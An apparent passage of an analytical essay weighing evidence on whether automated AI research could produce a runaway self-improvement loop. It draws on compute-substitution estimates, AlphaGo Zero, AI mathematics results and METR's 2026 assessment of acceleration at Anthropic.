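Even at an asymptote, where a measure of AI ability becomes infinite, the underlying improvement can be small. Suppose we measure an AI by how many tasks it completes, on average, between mistakes. An error rate of 1% gives 100 tasks, and 0.1% gives 1,000. If the AI then stops making mistakes, the measure becomes infinite, though reliability has risen only from 99.9% to 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizons have a similar weakness, since an AI could have an infinite time horizon on routine computer tasks and still be unable to learn on the job.

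This makes it hard to recognise a runaway loop while it is happening. Ord calculates that a measure of AI capability would never reach a vertical asymptote if it grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. Many people would nevertheless take those first three months as the start of one. Whether a curve has an asymptote depends on its whole future course, which no stretch of data can establish without strong assumptions. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how much further those times could fall.

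He also warns against taking comfort from any of this. Even if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never increased, people would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

### Whether chips would hold the loop back

In the model so far, computing power is fixed and extra researchers can make up for the lack of extra chips. But AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If every promising idea requires a huge experiment, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

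Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which is how economists describe how far one can replace the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips and a company responds by using 2% more computing power per researcher, the elasticity is 2. The company can fairly easily replace one with the other when the elasticity is above 1, but when it is below 1, each is of limited use without the other, like cooks and ovens in a bakery.

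The condition for a runaway loop depends heavily on this number:

- **Above 1:** growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, as before.
- **Exactly 1:** labour gets only part of the credit for research. If its share is half, λ = 0.8 has the effect of 0.4. That is below β = 0.6, so the loop in the left-hand column of the table would slow down.
- **Below 1:** a fixed supply of chips puts a ceiling on research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since a fixed staff of people could then have caused an explosion without AI.

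They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each, they estimated wages, staff numbers, the price of computing power and the amount used for research. Then they looked at how computing power used per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to staff.

They did this in two ways, one counting raw computing power and the other counting how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models. Such experiments became more expensive as models grew, even though each unit of computing power became cheaper.

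| Data used | Elasticity, counting computing power | Elasticity, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method of pricing chips | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Under the first approach, researchers can easily replace chips, and a runaway loop is possible. Under the second, the elasticity is effectively zero (the model doesn't allow negative values), so extra researchers without extra experiments would add nothing.

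Neither answer is solid. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as similar across all these checks, but 0.89 falls on the other side of the crucial line from 2.58. They also had no direct figures for how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. An error in that fraction would not matter if the true fraction stayed constant, but could badly distort the results if it changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of the computing power for research and development and final training runs only 10%.

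The assumption is especially a problem for the second approach, because it means the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The same training figures also appear on both sides of the calculation, so the close fit Whitfill and Wu report is weak evidence for the approach.

The outcome depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test a thousandth of the full size is reliable, a laboratory can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size experiment. That alone would be a one-off gain. But if each generation of AI researchers could learn from smaller experiments than the last, the shortage of chips would keep easing.

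Some improvements seem to help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training methods have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. In an extreme case, AI researchers could invent excellent new methods and gain little from them until someone built more chips. But researchers may have developed methods that suit large models only because they expected models to keep growing. In that case, they could look for other methods if chips became scarce.

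The supply of chips can also grow. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* describes two further loops, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* explains how money can form another loop, in which better AI raises economic output, which pays for more research. These loops could sustain growth even if software improvements alone could not. But chip factories take years to build, so these loops have much longer generation times than the software loop.

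### Naam's estimate

The technology writer Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He still expects very fast progress, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Naam's chart of the loop's strength cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which multiplies three quantities:

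- how much an increase in research effort speeds up the growth of software efficiency (λ/β in the simpler model)
- how much research effort increases with each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index
- how many points a gain in efficiency adds to the index

The loop keeps accelerating if the product of these quantities is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues set the first at 1, since efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they estimate that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points. To keep the loop accelerating, a 15-point improvement in AI would therefore have to make research about ten times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive with each point.

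They then compare this with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. For the loop to run away, research would have had to become about 12 times as productive over those 16 points. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in a survey, or 9% per point. The model measures the loop's strength in doublings. A fourfold gain is 2 doublings and the loop needs about 3.6, so on these figures it is a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

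That is a much smaller gap than Naam's, but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was between 1.3-fold and 1.6-fold, the same arithmetic makes the loop about five to nine times too weak, which is close to Naam's range. The result therefore depends mostly on how much AI has helped researchers. The best evidence for that is a survey that asked people to judge their own productivity. Two members of Cunningham's team, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

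The economist Noah Smith summarises Naam's other arguments in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Naam argues that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. That argument is already out of date, because METR, in its November assessment of Anthropic, found an acceleration and attributed most of it to AI. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Smith also discusses, accept that progress has sped up but argue that each unit of it costs more than the last.

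### A weak loop today and a strong one later

The best reply to Naam is that the loop's present strength is a poor guide to its strength once AI does most of the research. The 9% per point figure is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, the loop would already be just strong enough to sustain itself.

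There is also a reason to expect the loop to strengthen as AI does more of the work. Suppose people and AI do the same kind of work, and AI supplies a share s of the labour. Doubling AI's efficiency doubles only AI's contribution, so the loop accelerates only if s × λ > β. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, a loop in which AI does 10% of the work is 7.5 times too weak, well within Naam's range. Once AI does more than 75% of the work, the loop accelerates with the same exponents. The partial-automation formula is stricter, because it allows for tasks that only people can do, but it too gives the greatest gains near full automation.

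So Naam could be right about 2026 and the loop could still run away later. If AI takes over all the research and chips don't limit progress, whether the loop runs away depends on λ/β. Researchers can estimate this ratio by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The next table shows the result for several estimates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues list, using their assumption that research effort triples each year.

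| Yearly gain in efficiency | λ/β | Would the loop accelerate? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (training small models) | 0.4 | No |
| 2.5-fold (training the largest models) | 0.8 | No |
| 3-fold (training) | 1.0 | On the borderline |
| 3.5-fold (all improvements to software) | 1.1 | Yes |
| 10-fold (all improvements to software) | 2.1 | Yes |

Eth and Davidson made the same kind of comparison using data from several areas of machine learning and computer science. They found that AI software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, which would put the ratio above 1. Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress if nobody deliberately slowed it down.

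Their measure of research effort is the number of human researchers. This probably makes the ratio look too high, because those researchers also had far more computing power for experiments each year. If that computing power contributed to past progress, AI researchers with a fixed supply would achieve less than the ratio suggests. A probability near 50% seems reasonable, because different methods place the ratio on both sides of the borderline.

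AI might also never take over all the research. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to keep the work that falls between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify, even if AI does everything that can be written down as a task. He points out that many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and their product development has sped up only moderately. Patel thinks AI research is more like mathematics, where AI went from poor to superhuman within a few years because it could be trained on problems with checkable answers. Parts of AI research are like this, such as making a training program run faster, but it is much harder to check whether a new line of research will produce useful results in two years.

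An AI company could answer some of these questions fairly directly. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* notes that experts disagree widely about the effect of a large AI workforce, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest a way to test it. The company would randomly give some teams more researchers, others more computing power and others more of both, then compare their progress. Assigning human researchers this way would be expensive, but the company could use AI researchers instead. If doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips made little difference, the loop would probably stall, however intelligent they were.

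## What happened where machines passed human performance

Machines have already passed people at several demanding tasks, so we can check what followed. The main views of human level lead to different expectations:

- If human level is a trigger, progress should speed up sharply once machines reach it.
- If it is only a reference point, machines should pass through the human range at whatever pace they were already improving.
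- If the pace depends on how much AI research machines do, progress should speed up as they take over that work, even while they are still worse at it than people. Passing people at anything else should make little difference.

Most people who argue that human-level intelligence would trigger runaway self-improvement mean human-level ability across the board or in AI research, so no single game can refute them. But Go has the clearest record of a machine improving from beginner to champion level and beyond.

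### Go

DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games and beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. David Silver and colleagues' *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) describes how it started with the rules and random moves, then learned by playing against itself.

In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, and a search procedure used these suggestions and estimates to look ahead. The search usually chose better moves than the network did alone, so DeepMind trained the network to imitate the search and to predict the winner, which improved the next search. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games this way in three days.

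After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner, according to DeepMind. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. So it spent at most about 33 hours in the human range. Programmers had needed decades to improve earlier Go programs by the same amount, which suggests that the time machines spend in the human range depends heavily on the method.

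AlphaGo Zero's training curve rose most steeply during the first day, then flattened at around the level of professional players. If reaching human level triggered runaway improvement, the curve should have become steeper there. A longer run with a larger network took 21 days to match AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. In the next 19 days it gained only about 330 Elo points, enough to make it the favourite against Master at odds of between six and seven to one.

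AlphaGo Zero changed only the numerical settings of its network during training, not the network's design, the search or the learning algorithm, all of which researchers had designed. By the time it could beat any human player, it was no better at designing learning algorithms than when its moves were random. This counts against the idea that runaway self-improvement begins once a machine surpasses people at something intellectually difficult, but it doesn't show what would happen if the skill were AI research.

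### Mathematics

Mathematics is closer to AI research, which uses a lot of it. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems whose answers a program can check. When its hardest tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

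AI also solved famous open problems. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

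Steady improvement can produce a jump as sudden as the one from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. If most of the problems are about equally hard, a model that improves at a constant rate will fail nearly all of them for a long time and then quickly start solving nearly all of them.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives better evidence about the pace of AI progress. It combines several mathematics tests into one index and finds that progress sped up in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At the time, leading models solved almost none of the FrontierMath problems, so the speed-up began when models were far below the level of research mathematicians. It began because people had found a better way to train them.

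Epoch AI compared eight curves, including one that reaches infinity at a finite date. Two straight lines, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, gave the best predictions, though several accelerating curves did nearly as well. This result fits a change of method better than a runaway loop, at least up to April 2026.

Success in mathematics doesn't seem to have sped up progress elsewhere. Programming improved faster at around the same time, but probably because developers can train models on both skills by automatically checking their answers. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration, though it included only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The major proofs also came too late to explain the faster progress that METR found at Anthropic starting around October 2025. The proofs could still help AI research later,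 but refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't by itself make a model cheaper to train.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI research is where a runaway loop should appear first. On 5 November 2026, the evaluation group METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

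Their main published measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They compared score growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

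METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, the main estimate of 1.9 implies that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, because 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. The estimate for all developers would imply that AI alone made progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

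Machines were still below human level at much of AI research. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". If METR is right, machines sped up research considerably before they could replace researchers. This supports the view that the pace of research depends on how much of it machines do, and that they don't have to match people before it speeds up.

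Readers can't check much of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other AI developers. According to Cotra, METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are among the redacted parts.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the assessment as "commissioned by Anthropic". METR says it took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. A more realistic worry is that METR needs companies' permission to do this kind of work, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

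Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to appear to be advancing fast. But it also had a reason to report a lower number, because it would cross the threshold in its safety policy if AI doubled its rate of progress. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator.

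### Other explanations for the speed-up

The most obvious alternative explanation is computing power. Scores jumped when Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, reportedly part of a new tier of models larger than Opus. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have used more computing power than its usual trend would predict, in which case the jump might be temporary.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. A forum user who redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well. On this reading, part of the doubling was a one-off, and it would be a mistake to project all of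 it into the future.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute used for experiments, which helps researchers find better methods, could still have contributed.

Extra staff probably can't explain a doubling. Cotra estimates how much more research labour it would take, in three steps:

1. A model's ability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of the software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
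2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary increase might be about tenfold.

Anthropic could hardly have hired that many good researchers in a year, but the tenfold figure is also hard to accept. Under the formula for partial automation, researchers can't work ten times as fast unless AI takes over at least 90% of their former work, and METR found that AI still couldn't do the most important parts alone. Perhaps Anthropic replaced some human judgement with many cheap experiments. Otherwise, AI probably sped up the researchers by less than Cotra estimates, and something else contributed more.

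A new training method is one possible explanation for the acceleration at Anthropic, because progress has sped up by almost exactly as much before. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, when AI was doing very little AI research. That speedup roughly coincided with reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful answers. A doubling is therefore weak evidence of a self-improvement loop unless we also know its cause, and Anthropic redacted the evidence about the cause.

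### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies publish more dramatic numbers, but most measure activity or performance on one task. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR nevertheless inferred from the code figure that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, but notes that others at METR disagree.

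Anthropic also asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. At OpenAI, agents ran for a total of 3.1 workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this doesn't mean researchers produced 3.1 times as much, because several agents can run at once.

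| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 52 times | Speed of one piece of training code after a model rewrote it |
| 12 times | Anthropic employees' informal estimates of their own speed-up, reported by Cotra |
| 8 times | Code that each Anthropic engineer contributes per day |
| 3.1 | Workdays of agent running time at OpenAI per human workday |
| 1.9 times | Growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores, estimated by METR |

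The estimates in the second row deserve particular caution. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned an earlier figure of a fourfold productivity gain. Its author thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having employees do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. In May, METR (2026) criticised a survey in an Anthropic risk report for its small sample and its framing, and for counting a missing answer as a negative one.

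OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) cautions that overall progress probably won't keep pace with the activity figures it reports, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The figures are good evidence that AI has changed researchers' daily work, but weaker evidence of how much faster AI is improving.

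### Time horizons and the capabilities index

METR also tracks time horizons across companies. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and as much as 27 hours by November 2026, on newer and harder tasks.

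The length of task that AI systems can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days, by one estimate. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives earlier doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025. Changes in METR's tasks make the comparison rough, but it suggests that progress sped up in stages rather than at one threshold. The scale also has no point that marks human level, since a skilled person can do a 27-hour task by spending 27 hours on it.

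Equal multiples on this scale don't represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models had passed this easier range by 2025, so recent doublings may represent larger gains than many earlier ones.

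The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has also been rising faster. It had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026). The top score rose by about 19 points a year between those two models, or 1.4 times the trend, which matches METR's estimate for all developers.

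Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no scale of AI capability has equal units, so a gain of 14 points may be a larger or smaller improvement near the top of the index than near the bottom. This objection applies equally to claims that progress is steady and claims that it has doubled, but it doesn't affect comparisons of how long a particular piece of research takes.

Results from real work are much less impressive than the time horizons. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take people two to four hours, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. A 46% success rate suggests a time horizon of a few hours at OpenAI, about a tenth of the longest that METR measured.

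The gap is wider when models must succeed 80% of the time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of how long a task the same models can complete at that rate. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted.

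Some of this gap may come from requests that nobody could fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of real requests are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. But that would not easily explain why the internal figure grew so slowly. Naam's comparison gives good reason to doubt that benchmark gains translate fully into faster research. It includes little data from Anthropic, which has published less than OpenAI, so it can't show whether METR was wrong about the acceleration at Anthropic.

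### Tasks without checkable answers

Salvaggio argues that the recent gains are concentrated in work whose answers can be checked automatically, which is also what the benchmarks test. He accepts that the gains are real but denies that they show progress in the other abilities AI would need to improve itself exponentially.

METR's own results support him on this point. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on their coding and optimisation tasks.

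Salvaggio also describes an experiment in which agents received the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference. The agents had to design and run their own studies without seeing the papers, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents could build the software they needed, but they responded poorly to feedback and did not recognise when an approach had failed and they should start again.

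He concludes from this that a closed loop of AI agents would tend to repeat itself. Copies of one model may well share the same blind spots. But the loop at Anthropic isn't closed, because people choose its direction and experiments show which ideas work. So his criticism is stronger against predictions of full automation than against METR's finding that people and AI together are making faster progress.

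It also leaves open how long the weakness will last. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI's poor research judgement could become one if it doesn't improve, since people would still have to choose the experiments.

### Why no case isolates human level

In Go, we know roughly when machines passed people, but skill at Go gave them no way to improve AI. In mathematics, the same training methods improved proofs and programming together, so we can't separate the effects of the two. In AI research, machines didn't reach human level on a single date. They passed skilled people at writing and optimising code while remaining much worse at deciding what to test. During the same period, Anthropic also introduced larger models and probably better training methods.

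A sudden acceleration would not settle the question either. If progress sped up sharply in 2027, just as AI became able to do the last few research tasks that need people, that would fit the idea of a trigger at human level. It would also fit the partial-automation formula, in which removing the last bottleneck has the largest effect.

To separate the two explanations, we would need to observe the effects of research ability and all-round ability separately. If an AI ran a laboratory's research superbly but couldn't manage an ordinary office job, we could see whether the self-improvement loop needs all-round human-level ability. We could test whether all-round ability has any effect on its own with an AI that matched people at nearly everything but was kept out of AI research by its company.
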